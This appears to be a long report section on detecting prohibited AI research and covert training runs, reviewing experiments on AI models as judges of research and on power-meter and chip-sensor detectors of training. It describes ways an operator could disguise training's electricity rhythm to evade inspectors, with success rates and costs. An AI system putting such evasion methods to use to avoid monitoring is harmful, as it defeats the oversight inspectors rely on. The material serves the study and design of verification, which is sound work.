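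In one of Garland's examples, 10 percent of students write in a style within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must then falsely accuse at least 75 percent of those students. At a university with 10,000 students, that is about 750 false accusations, even if the detector falsely accuses no one else. If the university limits each student's risk of a false accusation to 1 percent, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI essays. Garland chose the numbers for illustration, but the trade-off holds for any detector that uses only the one essay.

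An established AI company's legal research may closely resemble the forbidden kind, just as some students' own writing resembles a machine's. Garland proposes collecting richer evidence, such as drafts, oral examinations and the student's earlier work. Inspectors could similarly examine the company's past code and interview its staff.

### Where intelligence helps

With a strong, plain signal, a simple detector is enough. If the two bell curves are six standard deviations apart, an alarm with a fixed threshold catches more than 99.9 percent of violators at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so a more intelligent detector can add almost nothing. With no signal, the total variation distance is zero, and no detector can have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Between these extremes, a more intelligent detector can come closer to the optimum, combine sources better, or think of new signals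 to collect.

How much a detector can gain by coming closer to the optimum depends on the evidence. With physical measurements, a fairly simple method can already be close. For example, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report a power-meter detector whose detection rate on simulated data was within 0.04 of the optimum, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

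With documents and code, the gap can be enormous, because a signal can be strong but very hard to interpret. A long message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a total variation distance of almost 1 from a string of random characters, since a detector with unlimited computing power could try every key and see whether readable text came out. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, so no real detector can do this. A similar problem can arise without encryption. A program's code may fully determine whether it contains a new training method, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the code learns little from it. Knowledge of AI research matters most here, because a detector can learn to recognize known methods from examples, but there are no examples of a method that nobody has published.

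Combining sources mostly takes statistics and good investigative judgment. In the search of 100,000 buildings, inspectors followed up only when both tests raised an alarm, which caught 81 percent of the hidden sites. A detector that added up the strength of the evidence from the two tests could catch 92 percent with the same 10 false alarms, because a pass or fail result discards how close each reading was to the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues mention other sources inspectors could use, including activity logs from the chips, taps on the network between them, whistleblowers and interviews. An analyst has to know which of these could be wrong for the same reason, and that seldom requires knowing how to improve a model.

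Of these improvements, only thinking of a new signal can raise the limit. It takes some knowledge of AI, because somebody has to know what forbidden work involves to work out what traces it would leave. For today's training methods, published knowledge is probably enough. Human experts can also do this in advance and build the result into an instrument, so a capped detector that reads the instrument doesn't need their expertise. An unfamiliar approach to AI might not leave the same traces. To predict its traces, an expert would have to imagine how the approach works, which is already part of inventing it.

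## Experiments on judging work one cannot produce

When the evidence is code and documents, a detector's success depends on how well it understands them. Experiments can measure how much understanding a judge needs by having the same people or AI systems attempt a task and also judge other attempts at it. Most use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on tasks with known answers, so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. A smaller number, nearly all since 2025, ask for judgments about AI research.

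### Finding mistakes in proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find mistakes in very hard mathematics. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote proofs for 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Expert graders spent more than 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake, and accepted 58 percent of the steps.

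Each of the three models then graded its own proofs. It agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than it had got right, and the reverse was true on only a few problems. This comparison sets a low bar for showing that checking is easier than producing, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps and so ties with the producer without any skill. Claude Sonnet 4 went some way toward doing this, since its scores over all the proofs imply that it approved nearly all the correct steps and more than half of the wrong ones.

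A fairer score averages a checker's success rate on correct steps with its success rate on wrong ones, so approving everything earns 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 87 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83. GPT-4.1 scored 56, because it approved about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about one in seven of the wrong ones. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open checkers, approved a step in which Gemini had shown that an equation holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

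The weaker of the 29 checkers tested failed by approving almost everything. The checkers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues think a checker may need some minimum solving ability. That minimum could still be well below the producer's ability. Gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 84 percent at judging whether a whole proof was right, about the same as OpenAI's o3 and six points below GPT-5.

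When gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length about each step, its score on a stricter measure rose from 60 to 71. Combining up to 16 of its quick judgments by majority vote gave almost no improvement, seemingly because a model's quick judgments go wrong on the same steps. The makers of a capped detector could therefore improve its accuracy more by giving it more time on each document than by running many copies.

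### When the producer is stronger than the checker

A detector may have to judge work by people or machines much more able than itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this by testing every pairing of 15 models as producer and checker. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems came from 12 standard test sets in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in plain language.

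The errors of stronger producers were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open checker, caught 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared producers only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so a difference in the problems doesn't explain the drop. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which the checker could notice, while strong models would make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. None of these models was trying to fool the checker, so a deliberate evader would presumably be even harder to catch.

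Checking skill generally rose with the checker's own ability to solve the problems, but the relationship depended on difficulty. On medium problems, checking accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it rose a little and then levelled off at around 65 percent, where guessing would score 50. On easy problems, small gains in solving ability brought large gains in checking accuracy once a model could solve about 90 percent of the problems itself. Capping a checker's ability therefore lowers its accuracy a lot on medium problems. It makes little difference on the hardest ones, but only because every checker in the study did badly on them.

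Some checkers seemed to work by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. When the problem was too hard for them, they got it wrong and rejected correct solutions. A detector that judged research this way would need to be at least as skilled as the researchers it monitored.

The study also shows how a good checker can help a weaker producer. On a set of moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong, the lead fell to 2.5 points. An evader with access to a good detector could get the same kind of help.

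### Training a model to check and not to produce

In general-purpose models, the abilities to check work and to produce it tend to improve together, because the same training improves both. A capped detector needs to be good at checking without being equally good at producing. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a proof and an experiment showing that this is possible.

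Their subject is reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. One kind, the implicit reward model, is an ordinary language model that can also write answers. Its score for an answer depends on how much more likely training has made it to write that answer:

**score = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training)**

Here β is a fixed positive number. Suppose the model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ. A higher score means a higher probability, but Razin and colleagues prove that the model's probability of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If the margin equals β, the factor is about 2.7. A model that wrote a correct answer once in a trillion tries before training might then do so about three times in a trillion and still rank every correct answer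 above every wrong one.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist but does not guarantee that training will produce one. In the experiment, training did. The researchers used Pythia-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters, and a version of the route problem in which the traveler must visit every town once and return to the start (a Hamiltonian cycle). For each map, the model saw one valid route and one invalid ordering of the towns. On new maps, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3 percent of the time. It never wrote a valid route itself, even for the maps it had trained on.

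This is the clearest evidence that a capped detector is possible in principle, but the task was easy to judge, and every training example was correctly labeled. No one has thousands of research ideas reliably labeled "dangerous" or "safe". Razin and colleagues also found that implicit reward models rely heavily on an answer's exact wording. Another common kind of reward model did better when the same answers were paraphrased or translated. A code reviewer with this weakness could overlook a forbidden method that its author described in unusual terms.

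In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found something similar when they taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. More training usually closed this gap, but it persisted in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to supply answers much faster than the ability to recognize them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also recognized some past stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers that they could not recall.

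Recognition therefore seems to need less exposure than production, which would help a capped detector that looks for known methods. But recognition was also slow to change. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but kept accepting the old one. A reviewer trained on a list of approved methods might likewise keep approving a method after inspectors had removed it from the list.

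### Refuting a wrong program

Judging can also be harder than producing. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, gave models incorrect programs that people had submitted to contests on Codeforces, and asked them to find an input on which each program gave the wrong output. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9 percent of the 324 programs. Its contest rating implies that it could have solved about 48 percent of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded on no more than 9 percent of the programs, though it could have solved an estimated 44 percent of the problems.

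Sinha and colleagues gave o3-mini a correct program to compare with the wrong one, but this didn't help much, and its success rate was 9.3 percent. So besides any difficulty solving the contest problem, the models had trouble with the separate skill of working out where two programs would behave differently.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of programs. Sinha and colleagues favored programs that had already passed many tests and removed those that random inputs could break, so they were comparing average problems with unusually subtle mistakes. The 48 percent is an estimate from ratings rather than a count of solved problems. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The task also required proof that a program was wrong, which is harder than giving a verdict. Every program in the set was wrong, so a model could have given the right verdict every time by calling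 each one wrong.

Similarly, a detector that must justify an accusation may be able to do the work itself and still fail to expose a flaw in someone else's.

### Predicting which AI research will work

Unlike a contest program, a research idea has no correct output to check, so it has to be tested by experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people or models can predict the results. Each question described two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which did better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from conference papers.

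Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs in their own area. The majority was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search older papers, was right on 64.4 percent. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human figure to 60 percent, but those experts were picked after their scores were known.

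On 45 pairs, the system answered 29 correctly and the expert majority 22, a sample too small to measure the system's lead precisely. Its 77 percent accuracy on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence of its ability. On average, the experts agreed with their own majority on about 75 percent of judgments, roughly as often as reviewers at a large AI conference agree about which papers to accept, yet the majority did no better than chance. Agreement among reviewers is therefore poor evidence that they have foreseen how an idea will turn out.

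Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent on the full set, and other leading models did little better. The older GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same examples, improving from 45 to 54 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent AI research. If they are right, a developer who withholds either one to limit a detector may also remove its ability to forecast. But the model doesn't have to be among the largest. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper models with special training matched or beat frontier models at a similar task, though only in NLP.

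Models without special training have done modestly better than guessing. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which models picked the better of two machine-learning programs without running them. Over 18,438 comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent. A rule that always favored the more complex program was right 50.8 percent of the time.

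Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of the newest models to predict how much each of a set of changes would affect a machine-learning solution's score. They took working solutions to eight past machine-learning competitions and had AI systems propose 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. They then ran the changes and compared the measured effects with the predictions for the 269 that gave usable results.

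| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Right about better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Opus 5.5 could usually tell whether a change would help, but its predictions explained only half of the variation in the changes' effects. Its accuracy also varied by task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues did not test human experts on these ideas.

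All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a forecaster with limited information should make moderate predictions. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the figure in the third column would equal its R², so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. But a detector of breakthroughs has to find the largest effects, and a sensible forecaster with this much information will predict only moderate improvements for most of them.

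Special training again makes a big difference. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a model trained only to predict what machine-learning programs will output. Its predictions matched the observed output for 77.9 percent of programs it hadn't seen, compared with 41.1 percent for the best general model in the comparison. Such a narrow predictor may be safer to use in a detector than a general model, although predicting the output of an existing program is a smaller task than predicting where an idea will lead.

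### Better at research than at foreseeing it

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between doing AI research and judging it. In the study, 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 AI models designed experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The experts and models only decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

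Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with less than half the compute, and was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this narrow measure, the best model now designs experiments better than the paid experts did.

Jaffe and Sherburn then used 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks to measure how well models could predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier ones. The crudest method is to guess that the score will be the same as last time. Random variation between identical runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the crude method's accuracy and that limit, and on the current trend would not close 90 percent of it until October 2030.

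So a model can do research well without foreseeing how it will turn out, because it can run an experiment, learn from the result and choose the next one accordingly. A detector that reads a proposal has no result to learn from. Research ability also depends on getting clear results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A detector with no scoring method at all would be at a greater disadvantage.

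The tasks were small and could be scored quickly and reliably, so the model's lead may not carry over to the largest research projects. The test also left out choosing which problems to work on. The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest humans measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

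### Grading finished research

Judging is easier when the research is finished and someone has written down what to look for. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could reproduce 20 published AI papers from scratch. The best agent earned 21 percent of the available points. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 earned 26.6 percent, while people with doctorates in machine learning earned 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work.

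The researchers also tested models as graders of these attempts. o1 agreed with human experts on about 84 percent of the requirements, compared with 48 percent for random answers. The same model could therefore judge a reproduction much better than it could carry one out. Its grading and reproduction scores measure different things, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

For each paper, Starace and colleagues spent weeks working with one of its authors to break the research into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers, each of which an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The model grading a submission only had to judge whether it met each requirement. Deciding what counted as success took the skill of the people who did the original research. A detector that used an approved list of training methods would also rely on experts to do the difficult part in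 advance.

Without such a list, it may take someone who could have done the research to tell whether it is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and nobody tested whether less expert readers would also have rejected the results. If those readers had accepted them, it would suggest that capable engineering can make weak research look convincing to less skilled judges.

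An AI reviewer policing a research ban would also have to judge whether a method is new. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 do this for 540 submissions from their experiment, with up to 100 steps per submission to search the literature. It sorted them into standard recipes, combinations of known parts, modifications of known parts, and inventions. It found no inventions in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. There may well have been none, so this result doesn't show whether Fable would have recognized one.

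### People as judges

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, makes the best-known argument that the skills needed to do a task well are often the same ones needed to recognize good work. They tested students on humor, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at about the 62nd.

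Critics mostly object to these self-estimates. Test scores and self-estimates both contain random error, so people with the lowest scores will tend to give estimates closer to average. If most people also think they are better than average, the famous pattern appears even when everyone judges themselves equally well. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods meant to avoid this problem and found little evidence of the effect.

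One of Kruger and Dunning's experiments is less open to this criticism and closer to a detector's job. They invited back 36 students from the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test and had each grade five other students' answers. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, and the weak students' grades 0.37, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. The weak students were worse judges, but they had some idea of which tests were better. A gap is expected in grammar, because grading an answer and giving one both depend on knowing whether a sentence is correct. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about work that takes invention or experiment.

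The sociologist Harry Collins is a partial counterexample. He spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, without doing the physics himself. He calls what he acquired "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a field as its members do, as opposed to the ability to contribute to it. In a 2006 test, one gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

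Collins and his colleagues got a similar result with color-blind people, who could pass as having normal color vision when answering questions about color. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. Collins attributes the difference to immersion. Color-blind people have spent their lives talking with people who see color, but few people grow up among those with perfect pitch.

An inspector with this sort of expertise could interview an AI company's staff and follow what they said without being able to build a model. But the physicists tested only whether Collins could talk like one of them, and nobody asked him to find a flaw in an experiment. He also needed years to gain this expertise, in a community that was willing to explain its work. Someone trying to evade inspection would have good reason not to do so.

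Human experts did no better than chance at forecasting in the NLP study, even though most had published on the topics they judged. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models beat specialists in another science as well. If these results are typical, human reviewers could not reliably replace an AI detector in judging where an idea will lead.

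### Quality and danger

All of these experiments test whether a judge can tell good work from bad, or successful ideas from unsuccessful ones. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a judge can identify dangerous research. The two abilities overlap, because an idea that doesn't work cannot advance frontier AI, but forecasting success is only part of forecasting danger.

A benchmark can measure an idea's quality within hours or days, so researchers can collect thousands of examples and train a judge on them. But an idea's danger depends on what others later do with it. The same efficiency gain could be used in a legal medical model or a forbidden general-purpose one, and its benchmark result would be the same. Some restricted research, such as work that would make training harder to monitor, isn't meant to improve AI, and a judge of quality isn't trained to flag it.

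Most of the tests also pose an easier question than a detector faces. Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than deciding whether a single idea is dangerous enough to flag, and in many tests the cases are split about evenly between the two answers. If only one idea in 100 were dangerous, a judge that was right 82 percent of the time, as Opus 5.5 was, would flag about 22 harmless ideas for every dangerous one. The people and models whose work was judged were also not trying to deceive the judges.

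Researchers could run a partial test by showing a judge older AI papers with the results removed and asking which methods would go on to save the most compute. The transformer, published in 2017, would be an obvious case to include. The judge would have to know nothing of what came later, which rules out nearly everyone who works in AI and any model trained on recent text. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by testing GPT-4.1 only on pairs of ideas in which at least one was newer than its training data. A test of danger would need much older papers, whose consequences have had time to appear, and a model trained only on text from before 2017 would probably be too weak to represent today's models fairly.

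## Experiments on recognizing AI training from its electricity use

A detector can look for AI training without interpreting documents, because a large training run uses electricity in a distinctive pattern over time. Several researchers have tested whether simple instruments can pick up that pattern, including when a site's operator tries to hide it.

### Why training has a beat

In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is over. They run near full power while calculating and use much less while exchanging results. Because they do this in sync, the whole site's power use rises and falls with every step.

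Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this rhythm to study its effect on electricity grids. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, calculation fills 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent on average during the exchange. Individual chips can swing much further. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths such swings, an H100's power use can drop by 80 percent almost instantly. If 50,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each did this together, the site's demand would fall by 28 megawatts, more than the average demand of 20,000 American homes. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes power recordings from real training runs that show the same rise and fall.

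At a site that serves a chatbot, each group of machines serves its own users without waiting for the others. Requests arrive at irregular times, so the mix of work changes from moment to moment, and the machines' power use does not rise and fall together. If 10,000 machines fluctuate in step, the total fluctuation is 10,000 times that of one machine, but if they fluctuate independently, most of the fluctuations cancel and the total is only about 100 times that of one machine.

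### Following the beat from outside

Owners of large data centers keep their power recordings private, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their power-meter detector on a simulated site based on Ko and Zhu's model. In half of the simulated cases, one large training run accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run and the small jobs stayed. The detector had to pick out the large run's strong beat among the weaker beats of the small jobs. Ko and Zhu had not modeled inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own deliberately noisy simulation of it.

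They also let the beat drift, because all the chips wait for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow a whole run for seconds to hours. The operator in the simulation controls everything behind the meter and knows exactly how the detector works, but inspectors own the meter and the operator can't alter its readings.

To follow a drifting beat, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and physicists later used to search for faint, continuous gravitational waves. It starts by cutting five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strong the swings are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that frame. Finally, it looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that stays on strong swings without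 jumping about:

**score = [sum over frames of ln(strength ÷ typical strength) − number of frequency steps] ÷ number of frames**

A frequency step is a move of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second between one frame and the next. A path that stayed at one frequency, with swings always 2.5 times the typical strength, would score ln 2.5, or 0.92, just above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. In one example of inference, the best path scored only 0.73 because it was made up of random fluctuations. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a computer can find the best one with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, since it needs to store only the best path so far to each frequency.

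At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker caught every training run when the beat was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent when it drifted most. In theory, the best possible detector would catch all of them, which accounts for the gap of at most 0.04 mentioned earlier. A test that looked for a beat at a single frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady beat, but only 59 percent when the beat drifted slightly and 23 percent when it drifted more. Knowing that the beat drifts made a big difference, but the designers could build that knowledge into the method as a simple rule.

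Two readings a second were enough for the tracker, provided that each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before recording would need about 3.4 readings a second. At one reading a second, the tracker caught only 33 percent of runs. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because each reading then covered both the high and low parts of a typical cycle. An ordinary billing meter, which records usage every 15 minutes, would be useless.

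### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the beat in training's electricity use, at a total of 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of the 46 settings. A variant they tested separately worked best, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows.

A frontier training run lasts for days or months, however, so inspectors can combine the evidence from many windows. The researchers kept a running product for each site, starting at 1. For each new window, they found the share p of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that scored at least as high, and multiplied the product by 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. An alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. At an innocent site the multiplier averages 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product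 ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent, however long the inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the method raised three false alarms.

With this test, inspectors would have caught 44 percent of runs using the strongest attempt to evade detection within an hour, 75 percent within six hours, and 87 percent within a day. They would have caught every run using the next strongest attempt within six hours. Of the 200 runs using the strongest attempt, 26 went undetected for the full day. For 25 of those, the evidence wasn't building up at all, so watching for a month would not have helped.

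A better analysis of the same readings might not have helped much either. Kimpson and colleagues replaced the tracker with a calculation that weighs every possible path instead of only the best one, and the share of windows caught under the strongest attempt at hiding rose from 28 to 36 percent. The hiding therefore seems to work mostly because signal is lost, rather than because the detector is flawed.

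Disturbing the rhythm to hide training requires extra compute, because it either leaves chips idle or makes the model learn less from the same amount of work. The researchers measured the second effect by training a small language model, with 30 million parameters, on a single chip. The model needed 93 percent more compute to learn as much under the strongest attempt, and 267 percent more under the next strongest, which hid 55 percent of windows. Adjusting the training settings to suit the strongest attempt reduced the extra compute only to 81 percent.

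Nobody has measured these increases at the scale of a frontier model, and they may be hard to predict. A published formula for training efficiency gave 163 percent for the second increase, well below the measured 267 percent. An evader could also accept the 93 percent increase if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, about seven months of progress would make up for the 93 percent increase, and about fourteen months for the 267 percent increase. Either increase would therefore delay an evader, and for longer if an agreement also slowed research.

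### Sensors next to the chips

Other experiments have used real chips, with sensors much closer to them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work in five-second samples. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read the chips' own sensors, which report nine quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also put a probe on an H200 but recorded it for 23.4 hours to test continuous monitoring.

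| Study | Readings per second | Tested on | Main result | Result on the hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | 2 or more | Simulated data center | At least 96% of runs caught, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% |
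| Kimpson | About 200,000 | One chip | 0.6% false alarms on text generation | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |

Each study tried different disguises, so the last column can't be used to rank the detectors. Kimpson's recordings didn't include the kind of disguise that had given the earlier chip-level detectors the most trouble.

A probe next to a chip can pick up details that a site meter cannot. The clearest in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings was the parameter update at the end of each training step, which does not happen during inference. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power and the current has a different pattern. The ways of disguising training that they tested reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent.

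Rahman and Tajdari's detector reads sensors already built into the chips, but the readings pass through software the operator controls. Their results hold only if the chips protect the readings from tampering, and chips with that protection do not yet exist. A probe on the cable avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to install and guard one at each chip, and a large site has tens of thousands of chips.

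Rahman and Tajdari also ran a five-round contest between detector and evader. In each round they invented new disguises, then trained the detector on examples of them. New disguises often fooled the detector from the previous round, but it caught every kind it had been trained on. The 43 to 87 percent in the table comes from the last round, in which the evader had studied the detector's inner workings and the detector had not seen the disguise before. The detector did much better when the AI training was spread across several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of it even when the disguise was new. A detector like this needs people, or a capable AI system, to keep thinking of disguises it hasn't seen.

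Kimpson's detector needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will be doing, and inspectors record the current it draws while it does only that. The detector then flags anything that looks different from that declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, which learn from examples of training, did worse on the same recordings. One completely missed a hidden training run, and the other flagged all inference of one permitted kind.

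The approach resembles the draft treaty's list of approved training methods, because the detector only has to recognize what is allowed. It might therefore detect a kind of AI training that nobody had predicted, as long as the current differed from that of the declared work. However, the detector's scores overlapped, ranging from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared work and from 0.66 to 0.71 for undeclared work. The inspectors' recordings also have to be complete and free of undeclared work. When Kimpson left the chip's idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have known that something was wrong. When the recordings included training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising an alarm on declared work. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and then test the detector with their own training runs.

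None of these detectors can do AI research. The site tracker searches a grid of 36 frames by 23 frequencies. The detectors next to the chips combine the results of 400 to 500 simple decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the current or the sensor readings. They all produce only a score, so improving them wouldn't bring them closer to inventing a training method.

### What a meter misses

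The site tracker's results are still predictions, because nobody has published a test of it on a real data center. Ko and Zhu based their figures on published measurements but could check the simulated recordings only loosely against public ones. Experiments on a single chip can't show whether the tracker would work, since the beat comes mainly from chips waiting for one another. On one Nvidia A100, an older chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4 percent of the chip's power.

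Some ordinary training runs may also have a beat outside the tracker's range of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds per cycle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measurements of large H100 jobs in which the swings repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Inspectors could search for slower beats by using longer frames. Training in which the chips don't wait for one another may have no common beat, and Kimpson and colleagues left it out of their main tests.

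Data centers may also smooth their power use for reasons other than hiding training. The batteries and filters in EasyRider would turn a rack's sudden swings into gradual changes. Southern Company, an American utility, now limits rhythmic swings to 10 megawatts where a site connects to the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The limit covers swings that repeat between once every ten seconds and five times a second. A meter might still detect swings within that limit, but not if equipment removed them completely. Inspectors would then have to put their meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves.

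A site that isn't training a model can also have a training-like rhythm in its electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of non-training work, including a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference whose requests arrive in regular bursts. They tested these with more elaborate detectors than the tracker alone, and the detectors flagged all five as training at least 97 percent of the time. Watching for longer makes this worse, because a steady innocent rhythm adds to the apparent evidence of training in every window. Inspectors could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but they would need access to the site to make the list.

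One of the five runs every step of training and then discards the updated parameters. It uses the same power as real training, so no detector that measures only power could distinguish the two. An alarm is therefore a reason for inspectors to ask questions, as an anomaly is in nuclear inspections.

The draft treaty's limits depend on the number of operations used in training, which is also hard to work out from a meter because some operations take much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at its declared settings. Extra measures, such as rerunning the declared work, lowered this to about 6 percent under the strictest conditions. The treaty also allows some smaller training runs, and their power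 use has a beat too. Someone would have to work out which run caused the alarm and whether it was over the limit.

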